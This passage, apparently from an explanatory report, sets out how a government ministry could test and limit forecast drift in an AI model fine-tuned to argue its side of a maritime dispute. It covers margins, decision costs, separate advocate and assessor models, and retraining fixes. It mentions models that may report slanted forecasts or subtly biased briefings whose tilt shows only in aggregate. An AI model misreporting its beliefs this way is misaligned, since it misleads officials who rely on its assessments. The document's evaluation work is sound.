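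If the model has to pass on every group of questions, the ministry doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because one lucky pass isn't enough. But repeated retraining increases the chance that some version passes by luck. If ten versions each had a true drift of 3 points and were tested independently, there would be up to a 40% chance that at least one would pass. The ministry should keep a fresh set of questions to test the version it intends to use.

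### Where the margin comes from

The ministry needs a reason for choosing 3 points, and it should set the margin before it sees the results. One option is to look at how much repeated training runs differ. If forecasts from several control models trained in the same way varied by about 1 point, a margin of half a point would fail many models by chance. Run-to-run variation therefore helps set the smallest sensible margin. Using it to set the largest acceptable margin would let a ministry with a noisier training process allow itself more drift.

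Another option is to accept as much drift as ordinary fine-tuning causes. In the ministry's stated answers, the control model moved 0.10 log-odds toward A, or about 2.5 percentage points at even odds. A ministry that would have installed the control model despite that shift might accept an equal additional shift from advocacy training. Because drift is measured from the control, the advocacy model would then be about 5 points from the original model.

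The ministry could also compare the model with its human analysts. A 3-point drift could matter even if two analysts who read the same dossier usually differ by 10 points, because their disagreements go in both directions and averaging several analysts removes much of them. People who have been arguing a side would be a fairer comparison. The debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study ended their preparation 7.2 points apart, or about 3.6 points for each side. The trained model's 7-point drift is about twice that per-side effect, although the debaters were judging facts rather than making forecasts.

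The best option is to ask what a shift would do to decisions. Suppose that arbitration is worth S(p − t) to A compared with staying out, where p is A's true chance of winning, t is the chance at which A breaks even, and S is the difference in value between winning and losing. A model tilted by b reports p + b, so the ministry wrongly goes to arbitration whenever p is between t − b and t. If f is the density of cases near t, the average loss per decision is

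$$\int_{t-b}^{t}S\,(t-p)\,f\,dp=\frac{S\,f\,b^2}{2}$$

Say that S is $1 billion and that A's true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so f = 1 (both assumptions are invented). A 7-point tilt then costs $2.45 million per decision, a 3-point tilt $450,000 and a 1.5-point tilt about $110,000. A ministry willing to lose $500,000 per decision would set its margin at

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5}{1000}}\approx0.032$$

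or about 3 points. The square in the formula means that small drifts cost little, which is a good argument against insisting on zero.

This method needs a value for S, and some outcomes, such as a clash between patrol boats, are hard to value. It also averages over many decisions. If the minister will make only one, and A's chances are close to the break-even point, even a small tilt could change that decision. Still, the ministry can use this method to set the margin, then use the variation between runs to check that it can measure drift that small. If it can't, it needs more questions or more training runs rather than a wider margin.

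### Stricter limits for some kinds of drift

On a single decision, a random error of 7 points does as much harm on average as a consistent tilt of 7 points, and the Brier score penalizes both equally. The two have different effects when forecasts are combined. Suppose a plan has four steps that must all succeed, each with a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded. The plan has about a 6% chance of working. If the model adds 7 points to each step, its estimate is 0.57⁴, or about 11%. With independent random errors, the estimate would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, but it would still average about 6%.

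The ministry can also reduce random error by asking the model again or averaging several models, but averaging leaves a shared tilt unchanged. People are also less likely to notice a tilt. An official of A will probably check an unexpectedly gloomy forecast but may not check a cheerful one. Phan and colleagues similarly point out that each choice of emphasis in slanted writing can be defensible, and the bias shows only in aggregate. The ministry should therefore set a tighter limit for tilt than for random error.

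The limit should also be stricter for topics that the model was never trained to argue. Drift on these topics has no benefit to weigh against the harm, since the ministry gains nothing from a model that overestimates A's wheat harvest. It is also harder to guard against, because a minister who knows that the model writes A's speeches can treat its views on the reef with caution, but has no reason to doubt its views on wheat. Drift on the dispute may do the most harm, since the minister mostly asks about it. That is a reason to set the limit for the dispute by how drift affects decisions, as above, but not to allow more drift on other topics.

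The limits might be 3 points for claims argued in training, 2 for related claims and 1 for distant facts. Testing a 1-point limit takes nine times as many questions as testing a 3-point limit if the answers vary equally. Answers about well-known facts should vary less between the trained and control models, so the actual increase should be smaller.

### No drift, a limit by use, or two models

Zero drift is a reasonable aim but doesn't work as a test. The argument for requiring it is that the intelligence directive forbids analysts to shape assessments for advocacy, with no exception for small amounts, and that nobody can stretch such a simple rule under pressure before a summit. But no finite number of questions can show that drift is exactly zero, and with enough questions almost any fine-tuned model would differ detectably from the control. In practice the ministry would either reject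 the retrained version for drift that does very little harm, or be tempted to ask so few questions that it found none.

It is more practical to set the limit according to how the model will be used. A model that only drafts speeches could drift a good deal without misleading the minister, while one that advises on arbitration needs a tight limit. US purchasing rules already work somewhat like this, though without numerical limits. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's contract templates for neutral and truthful AI let each part of the department adapt the wording to the context and risk of a purchase. However, people don't keep to the approved use, and a minister with the speechwriting model open is likely to ask it how strong the case is.

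The ministry could instead keep two models, one trained to argue and one, probably the original, for assessments. Governments already give these jobs to different people. The intelligence directive covers analysts, not the lawyers who argue a country's case before a tribunal. With two models, drift in the advocate would no longer matter directly to the minister, and the ministry could give the assessor a dossier of the facts the advocate learned in training.

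Separating the advocate from the assessor has its own problems. The original model may also be biased, so its forecasts still need checking against outcomes. If the assessor reads the advocate's speeches as background, it may pick up their slant, since Geng and colleagues found that reading one side's texts can shift a model's stated views. The advocate also needs some idea of the truth, because it can't prepare for B's attacks on the weak points in A's case without seeing them itself.

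Separate models look best for this ministry, because a wrong assessment costs much more than keeping the original model. If the ministry can afford to run only one model, the next best choice is to set drift limits by use, and the model has to meet the limit for the most demanding question anyone is likely to ask.

### Deciding before the diagnosis

The ministry still doesn't know for certain whether its model's belief has changed or only its reporting, but it can reject the model for assessments because the minister will get 57% instead of 50% in either case. The forecasts have shifted by at least 6 points, which exceeds the margin of 3. The original model was calibrated, so the shift isn't correcting an old tilt toward B. If the outcomes weren't known yet, the ministry should want evidence of such a tilt before using the trained model.

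The diagnosis still matters for choosing a repair. The ministry can rerun the forecast test with a different prompt or role to check whether that change is enough. If it isn't, the ministry will probably have to retrain the model or go back to the original.

Passing the forecast test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model could give accurate probabilities and still leave B's best precedents out of a briefing, or recommend different decisions from the same forecasts. So the retrained version must also pass the tests of stated answers and indirect reasoning before the minister relies on it.

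### Reducing the drift

If the ministry trained its model with a LoRA adapter, the quickest response is to switch the adapter off for assessments. This effectively gives the ministry two models for little more than the cost of one. Staff may forget to switch it off, so the software should choose the setting and record it with every answer. Each assessment should also start in a fresh conversation so that no speech is in the context.

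Another response is to mix straight assessments into the advocacy training. Alongside each speech for A, the model would see a neutral question about the same claim and the original model's answer. This should teach it that the two requests need different answers, as happened when Slocum and colleagues trained a model to pretend on request. The model may learn to give balanced answers only to questions that look like the training examples, so the test has to use claims and wordings left out of training.

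Phan and colleagues introduced consistency training in May 2026 to reward a model for treating opposing sides alike. They trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts in two groups. For one group, a judge model placed each reply on a scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Replies near the middle earned the most, but noncommittal replies earned little. For the other group, the model earned more for helping fully with a request from either side. They needed both rewards because a model can look balanced by hedging everything, or look helpful by arguing whatever the user wants. On their own test, symmetry of rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. On Anthropic's pairs, which use quite different prompts, the score rose from 82% to 98%.

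Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness. Symmetry improved, but helpfulness fell by about as much, so telling the ministry's model to be balanced may just make its answers vaguer.

Consistency training is better suited to correcting a briefing's tone than its conclusions. With A's and B's accounts as the two examples, it would pull the model toward the midpoint between them, which is wrong if the evidence favours A. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the middle position isn't necessarily the consensus, and that a lopsided pair of examples would train the model to treat a skewed position as balanced. Their topics came from US and Western politics, and they tested only single replies. A ministry using this method would still need the forecast test, since a briefing can be even in tone and still give A 57% when the right figure is 50%.

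Any of these repairs can stop working when the ministry trains the model on new speeches or the supplier changes the underlying model. The ministry should retest after every update and require suppliers to report changes, as the US contract clause does. It should hold each new version to the original margin, measuring drift from the original baseline and using a control model that has been through the same number of updates. If the ministry compared each version only with the previous one, five updates that each added 1.5 points of drift would all pass, and the model would end up 7.5 points from the original baseline.
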